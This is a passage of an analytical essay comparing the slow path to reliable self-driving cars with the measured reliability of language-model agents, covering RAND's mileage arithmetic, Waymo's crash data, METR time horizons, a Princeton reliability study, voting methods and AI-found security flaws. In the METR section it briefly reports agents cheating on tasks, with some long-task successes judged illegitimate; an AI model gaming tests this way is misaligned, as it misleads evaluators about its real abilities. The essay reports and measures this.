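Karpathy told Patel that the history of self-driving cars goes back to the 1980s, citing a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Google started its project, now the company Waymo, in 2009, and Karpathy had his almost perfect ride in one of its cars around 2014.

That ride was very weak evidence of reliability. If it covered 20 miles without a mistake, the rule of three supports a claim of at most one mistake about every seven miles. Patel's figure for human drivers is one every 400,000 miles. A driving examiner will pass a person after an even shorter drive, but the examiner can assume that the person also knows what a flooded road is, which nobody could assume about the car.

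Companies made confident forecasts in those years:

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020 |
| 2016 | Tesla: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive that year |
| 2016 | Ford: a driverless car in commercial ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford gave up on Argo, its self-driving partner, in 2022 |
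| 2017 | General Motors: robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| 2019 | Tesla: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in 2025, with an employee in the car |

Waymo did start a taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, but most of its cars still had an employee behind the wheel. It launched the driverless version for the public there in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.)

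Brin predicted five years and Waymo took eight, which is not a terrible forecast. But Waymo is the company that succeeded. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and Apple abandoned its car in 2024. Judging the delay from Waymo alone leaves out the failures, like a survey of software overruns that omits cancelled projects.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three then gives the number of miles without a death that would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is no worse:

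2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, less than half of one percent of that distance.

The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume that nobody dies. Other claims take much longer to establish, although injuries are common enough to make testing practical:

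| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

At the mileages in the last row, a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing the test. Bigger improvements take fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, a car with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles, and one only 5% better would need 215 billion.

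Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing a car. Waymo collected most of its miles after it had opened to the public, much as Bell learned how reliable its telephone switches were by running them. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's safety page. They would have passed 275 million in early July at the rate Waymo has reported, which is more than 4 million miles a week.

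That doesn't complete the proof, because people have died in crashes involving these cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him. Neither Waymo seems to have caused the crash, but the human death rate also includes people who died through someone else's fault. With two deaths, the same method requires about 580 million miles.

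The calculation also assumes that the cars and the way people use them don't change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini on this assumption. Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities since 2020, so its early miles around Phoenix are weak evidence about a new version in Denver.

### Waymo's crash record

Because deaths are so rare, Waymo mostly compares its cars with human drivers on more common events. These are its figures to June 2026, in crashes per million miles:

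| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row depends on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The company counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same counties. It leaves out human driving on freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

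Other features of the comparison favour Waymo. The human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data for a comparison with sober drivers. The figures therefore show whether replacing today's drivers would prevent crashes, but not whether the car is better than an attentive person in a new car. The data also include almost no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

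Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies a lot between cities, mainly because human crash rates do. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49.

IIHS reached a similar result by a different method. It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Choosing which crashes to count takes some judgement, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than people. Still, the agreement on injuries supports the company's numbers.

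Waymo's rate of airbag crashes roughly halved as its cars drove more miles. In an example on the company's safety page, the cars had 34 airbag crashes in their first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The later overall rate of 0.29 per million over 271.3 million miles implies about 45 more crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.22 per million. Part of the drop may come from the mix of cities. Other drivers also limit how far the rate can fall. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and better software can't prevent every rear-end collision caused by another driver.

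### Remote help

Waymo's service was running in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The best figures on how it runs come from California's regulator. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state that September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

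National figures are less certain. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, cites a Bloomberg estimate equivalent to more than 900,000 rides a week, which may be too high. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between April and June. If they drove as many miles per ride elsewhere as in California, that would be a little under 600,000 rides a week.

When a car can't work out what to do, it can ask a person at a remote centre, who may tell it which lane to take or suggest a path. Karpathy told Patel that companies had not so much removed the driver as "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. In California the cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 200 miles.

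The number of nines depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo is at about 96% per ride, less than two nines, if needing help counts. If only injury crashes count, its national crash rate implies about one failure per 180,000 rides in California, or more than five nines. Remote help is a large part of how the service reaches the second figure with software that reaches only the first on its own. It works because the software usually detects its own uncertainty, and the car can then usually slow down or stop.

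In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and both cars, running the same software, misjudged where it would go. Waymo recalled the software. In December 2025 it issued another recall, covering more than 3,000 cars, because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The federal safety regulator was already investigating, and Austin's school district had reported more violations after Waymo said it had updated the software. In 2026 Waymo also stopped driving on freeways for more than two months.

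As with language models, identical copies of the driving software failed together, and some faults came back after they were repaired. A low crash rate so far therefore doesn't guarantee that the next version will be as safe.

### Tesla's service

Tesla is trying to do the same job with cheaper cars that rely mainly on cameras. Karpathy, who used to run the project, told Patel that this approach would scale better than Waymo's. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. More than a year later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, still described progress as slow.

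Tesla's robotaxi service then grew faster. The fleet's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). In November, IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) listed seven cities, all in Texas and Florida, where customers could ride without an employee in the car. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that the company didn't make clear whether this includes supervised driving.

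Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have nearly four injury crashes per million miles, so even one million unsupervised miles could provide some evidence about Tesla's safety. But outsiders need to know which miles were unsupervised and how many crashes happened during them. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies it studied did not publish their driverless miles.

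### What caused the delay

Regulation explains little of the delay before 2020. In 2017, Arizona let Waymo test cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, but the company took about three more years to open a driverless service to the public there. When Tesla started in Texas, the state required no special permit for driverless cars, but Tesla still kept an employee in the car. Regulation did affect where Waymo could expand. California's regulator did not approve its expansion into Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026.

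Cost also affected the size of the service more than its starting date. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 62,000 minivans from Chrysler and up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar, but its commercial fleet had only about 2,000 vehicles in August 2025, so the supply of cars was not the limit. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that Waymo's service was not yet economical. Waymo's cars now drive almost half of their California miles without a passenger, and they also send requests for remote help during those miles.

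The effect of caution is harder to separate from the state of the software. A company may keep an employee in the car because its software isn't safe enough, or because it can't show that the software is safe. RAND's calculation suggests that even if the software had been safe enough in 2014, showing it would have taken years. Moving faster was risky too, as Cruise found in October 2023, when one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the service never recovered.

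Before 2020, developers probably spent most of their time on software and on gathering enough evidence to trust it. Money and permits have probably mattered more since. This supports the comparison with systems software, where working versions also existed years before dependable ones. The comparison is less well supported for agents whose mistakes do little harm. Karpathy argued that the gap between a demonstration and a product is large where the consequences of failure are too severe, which he thought was true of serious software engineering but not of casual programming.

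### Whether newer methods shortened the work

Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving cars went on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who is waving traffic down the road. Language models and models trained on images now provide much of this from the start. Deploying an AI system in a new field might therefore be more like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced. He thought the models still had many gaps and that nobody fully understood how much they provided from the start. But he granted that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in some ways than a general one.

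The later pace of expansion fits Patel's argument. Waymo reached its first four cities over about four years, from Phoenix in 2020 to Austin in 2024, and then added about ten more in less than two. In one week of October 2026, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Newer learning methods may have helped, but so would experience, investors' money and regulators who had seen the service work elsewhere. No one has published a comparison that separates these causes.

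Growth has also been less steady than the number of cities suggests. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026 if that rate continued. California's weekly rides in September 2026 were only about 8% above their April peak.

Better learning methods can reduce the work of building driving software, but they do little to reduce the miles needed to measure its death rate. At 4 million miles a week, a completely new version of Waymo's software would need about 16 months without a death to pass RAND's easiest test, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

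## How reliable language-model agents have become

Language-model agents can attempt much longer tasks than they could in 2024, but longer tasks give them more chances to fail. Partway through a long task, an agent often doesn't detect that something has gone wrong, so one early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. A Waymo car, by contrast, can usually stop and get help from a person when it can't determine how to proceed.

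### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. If it gets 99% of steps right, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

By the same formula, the agent can complete a task of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps half the time, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues argued that people who look only at short tests can therefore miss rapid progress on long ones.

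Real agents can be more or less reliable than these assumptions imply. A coding agent that runs its program and sees an error message can fix the fault, so a wrong step need not ruin the task. But an agent that has misread a travel date may base its next ten steps on the wrong day.

### Ord's half-life

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, an American research institute. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate varies with the time people need. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*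 explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

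*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

If an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This explains why an agent that can do an eight-hour task may fail at a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row.

The longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* is *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the rule gives:

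| Success rate required | Longest task | If *T* is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | *T*/3.1 | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | *T*/6.6 | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | *T*/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | *T*/693 | 1 minute |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those early results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data are.

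The rule did not hold for the people in METR's study. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so under the rule they should have completed only about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the graph mixed people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

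### Testing the rule on newer models

Later models fit the half-life rule less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the figures in METR's data file as they stood in October 2026. The last column below is the 80% horizon that the half-life rule would predict:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
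| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 124 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 186 minutes | 336 minutes |

The rule is too optimistic for all six models, by a factor of between 1.4 and 3.3. For any single model this could be chance, because the estimates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours). The six results also aren't independent, since the models attempted the same tasks. But the error is always in the same direction, and METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50%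 horizons, while the rule predicts they would be 3.1 times shorter.

Ord changed his mind after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the scale and *k* shows how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. If *k* is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls. Hamilton found that *k* was clearly below 1 for all the AI models and about 0.6 for most of them. For people it was 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life. They do better than his rule predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

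Agents are highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon is 17.4 hours, the half-life rule gives a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes (17.4 hours divided by 69). On METR's curve, its odds of failure fall from 1:1 to 1:4 when the task becomes 5.6 times shorter. Reaching odds of 1:99 takes about 3.3 reductions of that size, which makes the task about 300 times shorter, or three and a half minutes. A Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons gives less than two minutes.

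Nobody knows which of these is right. When Hamilton fitted both kinds of curve to all the data, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve did, and Ord concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Whether the failure rate really falls

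An agent's measured failure rate can fall over the course of a task even if the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour of work, and the other half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. Its overall failure rate therefore falls from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, although the rate for each kind of task stays the same, because most of the tasks it is still working on in the second hour are easy.

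Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any curve of METR's type if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. All six models in the table meet that condition. Ord's half-life model could therefore still be right for each task, with the half-life varying between tasks.

Repeated runs suggest that tasks differ a lot in how often an agent succeeds at them. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

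Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model ran each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the 48-step version. The failure rate also rose as the 48-step runs went on, the opposite of what Ord had inferred from METR's curves.

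In a further experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little from producing more answers. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps, but longer lists explained only about half of it. These are small models doing artificial arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large model writing software. But the experiment shows that multiplying success rates from short tests can overestimate an agent's chance of completing a long task.

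### How fast the horizons have grown

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In its original paper, METR found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

Reliability on tasks of a fixed length has improved quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, completed about half of the software tasks that took a person an hour. On METR's curves, Opus 4.6 completed about 81% of them a year later, and Claude Mythos Preview about 91%. Mythos Preview's rate reaches the first nine (90%), which Karpathy associated with a working demonstration.

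The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has not shrunk, though. If a company gives each new agent tasks as long as its 50% horizon, the agents will keep failing half the time. To get 80% reliability, the company has to assign shorter tasks or wait for a better agent. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours is slightly shorter than the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier.

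Higher reliability takes longer to reach. Under the half-life rule, each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, so getting back to the same task length takes 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the recent pace. On METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, going from 99% to 99.9% would take about 18 months. Either way, steady exponential growth would make the time per nine roughly constant, much as in Karpathy's rule. This assumes that the trend also holds at 99% and above, which METR expects but has not measured.

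METR's tests are also nearing the limit of what they can measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of these, estimating the times for the others. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, including the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

Cheating has made the numbers even harder to interpret. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. According to Metavert, METR also reviewed other agents' apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

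Even an accurate score may not predict how well agents do ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

### The Princeton study

METR's horizons combine how capable an agent is with how dependable it is. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to separate the two. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

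The agents did two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and combine several pieces of information. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with simulated customers who want refunds, changes and cancellations. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answers in the scoring key, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26.

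Every agent did each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of the instructions, made its tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After finishing, the agent rated its confidence in its work. Another language model then checked the records for broken rules.

From these runs the researchers calculated twelve metrics, in four groups:

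| Group | What the metrics measure | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same actions, take them in the same order and cost the same | Outcomes still varied a lot; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness (3) | How well accuracy holds up under tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Already high for faults and formats; modest improvement for rewording |
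| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Confidence matched success much better; it separated successes from failures better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules and how serious the harm is | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds were still the most common |

Predictability includes both calibration and the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, and an agent can have the first without the second. An agent that is 70% confident about every refund, and right about 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an airline decide which refunds to check.

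The metric for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of:

(2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. If the airline's policy allows a refund and the agent approves it in three of five runs, *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. Four successes give 0.36. Five successes or five failures give 1, because the score measures only how consistent the agent is.

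The small number of runs also affects the score. If an agent's result on every task were a coin toss, its expected score over five runs would be 0.2 rather than zero, because some tasks would have the same result in four or all five runs by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues measured overall reliability by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. This average rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

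### How much the average hides

The overall score makes progress look slower than some of the separate results do because it leaves out safety, where the newest models improved clearly. The researchers left it out for good reason, since an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But an agent can therefore stop breaking the airline's rules without its overall score rising.

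Two of the three robustness metrics had little room to improve because most models already scored close to the maximum. Two-thirds of the consistency score measures whether the agent takes the same steps at the same cost each time. That may matter to an auditor, but probably not to a customer whose refund is correct every time.

The tests were also narrow. With only 26 airline tasks, the τ-bench score for consistent outcomes rises by almost 0.04 if one task goes from three successes in five runs to five. The researchers built only one kind of agent for each set of tasks, and they acknowledge that other designs could give quite different results. They also relied on a language model to judge whether agents broke rules. However, the finding that outcomes vary between runs doesn't depend on the averaging, and it matters to anyone who uses an agent without checking its work.

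A more basic objection is that a capable enough agent would also be reliable. This must eventually be true of consistency in outcomes, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on each task scores 0.96. But the same formula can give a lower score to an agent that has become far more useful. If an agent's success rate on each task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to zero, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%.

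This may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results. METR's curves show failures on hour-long tasks becoming much rarer, while the Princeton score largely excludes that improvement. The falling failure rate matters more to an airline that only wants fewer wrong refunds. If the airline also has to decide which refunds to check, it needs the agent to indicate reliably when it is likely to be wrong, and on GAIA some of the newest models had become worse at that.

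There is little evidence on later models. Both studies stop around the middle of 2026, and Metavert found no usable horizon in METR's data for any model newer than Claude Mythos Preview.

### Checking and voting

Ord's rule assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake, but an agent could use extra computing power to check each step. In the 2025 debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers, what it would mean if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell because it triple-checked everything. Narayanan said that this would be very convincing, since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could make agents reliable without new ideas.

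Sinha and colleagues studied one reason why long tasks go wrong. They gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to look up the numbers for a few words at a time and keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but the models' accuracy at each step still fell as it went on. Models, including larger ones, made more new mistakes when the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. Models that reasoned before answering were largely free of this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

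Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). An agent that got 99% of moves right and never corrected itself would have practically no chance of finishing.

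The researchers split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, they made fresh requests to a small, cheap model, giving it only the current position, the previous move and the method for choosing the next one, so it had no long record of earlier mistakes to copy. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong, and repeated the request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. The system made every move correctly.

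If each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the wrong answer when the winner needs a lead of *k* votes is:

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

If each answer is 99% accurate and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 970,000, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle is 34%. A lead of four votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in 96 million and raises the chance of completing the puzzle to 99%, with only about four requests per move. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the effort needed for each additional nine of reliability rises far more slowly than when testers wait for faults to appear.

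This method needs an unusual kind of task, one that someone has divided in advance into small steps. Each step must need only a short description of the current state, and the answers must be easy to compare so that the system can count votes. Meyerson's team supplied the procedure for solving the puzzle, so the model never had to work out a plan.

Most importantly, voting works only if the right answer is the model's most common answer at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time at some step and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three lowers its chance of being right to 23%. Using a different model for some of the votes would help only where that model doesn't make the same mistake.

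Parts of an airline agent's job, such as finding a fare in a booking record or applying a written refund limit, could meet these conditions. A coding agent can often do better than voting, because it can run its program and see whether the tests pass. But an agent that has to decide whether a scanned death certificate is genuine has no such test, and asking it again may produce the same wrong judgement.

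## Whether AI can do the reliability work itself

The builders of OS/360, Multics and the Space Shuttle's software relied on human programmers, who took a long time to hire and train. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. If agents can also find and repair faults, they could supply the labour that those projects lacked. This would refute the fourth premise of the comparison, that nothing offsets the old causes of delay.

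### No silver bullet

In his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

Brooks separated accidental difficulties, which come from programmers' tools and methods, from essential ones, which come from the job the program has to do. When Multics programmers could test their system only once a day, they had an accidental difficulty that faster computers later removed. An airline whose refund policy has 30 exceptions has an essential one, because its software must handle all 30 no matter which language programmers use.

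If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of the work, removing them all reduces the work by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which reaches ten only when *a* is 90%. Brooks thought that better programming languages and similar advances had already removed so many accidental difficulties that essential ones took up most of programmers' time. If so, removing the remaining accidental difficulties would cut the work by less than half.

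The forecast only ran to 1996, so nothing AI does now can refute it. The arithmetic still applies, but AI can help with more than accidental difficulties. For example, an agent can point out that two of the airline's exceptions conflict, or suggest a simpler policy. The share of the work that still needs people now limits the gain. If AI does 80% of the work without human help and people do the rest as before, human labour falls fivefold, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it further.

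### Old faults in well-tested software

AI has made some of its clearest progress in finding faults. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model rated thousands of its findings as high or critical in severity. Many of the flaws were 10 or 20 years old, and the oldest, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27.

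An agent ranked a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a serious fault. A file that only defined constants got a 1, and a file that processed raw data from the internet got a 5. Copies of the agent then took one file each, starting with the highest ranked. They read the code, guessed what might go wrong and ran the program to find out. In almost every case, people did nothing between giving the first instruction and receiving the report.

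One of the faults was in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use to decode video. A common video format divides each frame into numbered slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The number 65,535 in this table means that the block belongs to no slice. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536. The last slice then gets the number 65,535, so FFmpeg treats blocks that don't exist as part of that slice and writes outside its own memory.

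A programmer made the underlying mistake in FFmpeg's code in 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 made it exploitable. Researchers had tested FFmpeg with millions of random video files without finding it.

The OpenBSD fault, which let an attacker crash a machine over the internet, involved the same kind of overflow as the binary search fault in Java. When a computer sends data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD didn't check where a reported range started. It compared positions by subtracting one from the other, and if they were about 2.1 billion apart, the result overflowed and had the wrong sign. A start at that distance could therefore meet two seemingly incompatible conditions required for a crash, that it came before a gap in the received data and that it came after the last byte received.

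Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, and those runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* disputes the originality of another of the model's finds, a 17-year-old fault in the operating system FreeBSD. It says MIT fixed the fault in its own copy of the code in 2007, so the model may have remembered the fix. That would make the find less impressive but still useful, because the fault remained in FreeBSD until 2026. Programmers who fix one copy of a fault often don't know where the others are, and a model that remembers the fix can look for them.

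### Reading code instead of waiting for failures

Reliability grows slowly under the *k*/*t* formula because random testing takes a long time to hit rare inputs, and the inputs that trigger the OpenBSD fault are extremely rare. If the last byte received is 1,000 bytes past the start of the gap, only about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible starting positions, or one in 4.3 million, pass both comparisons. The connection must also have exactly one gap, and the rest of the report must look valid.

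An agent that reads the code can find a fault without waiting for a rare input to trigger it. For example, it can notice that FFmpeg's slice counter can go higher than the table allows, work out which input would cause this, and build it. The effort needed depends on how hard the fault is to recognise, which may have little to do with how often it causes a failure.

This could change how the cost of reliability grows. In the earlier example with *k* = 100, programmers made 230 repairs for each added nine. The OpenBSD search cost very roughly $500 per finding. If every fault cost that much to find, each nine would cost about $115,000, while the cost of random testing would rise tenfold with each nine. This estimate is optimistic, since the remaining faults are probably harder to recognise. Searchers also can't tell how reliable a program is from a search that finds nothing, unless they know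 what share of faults they miss.

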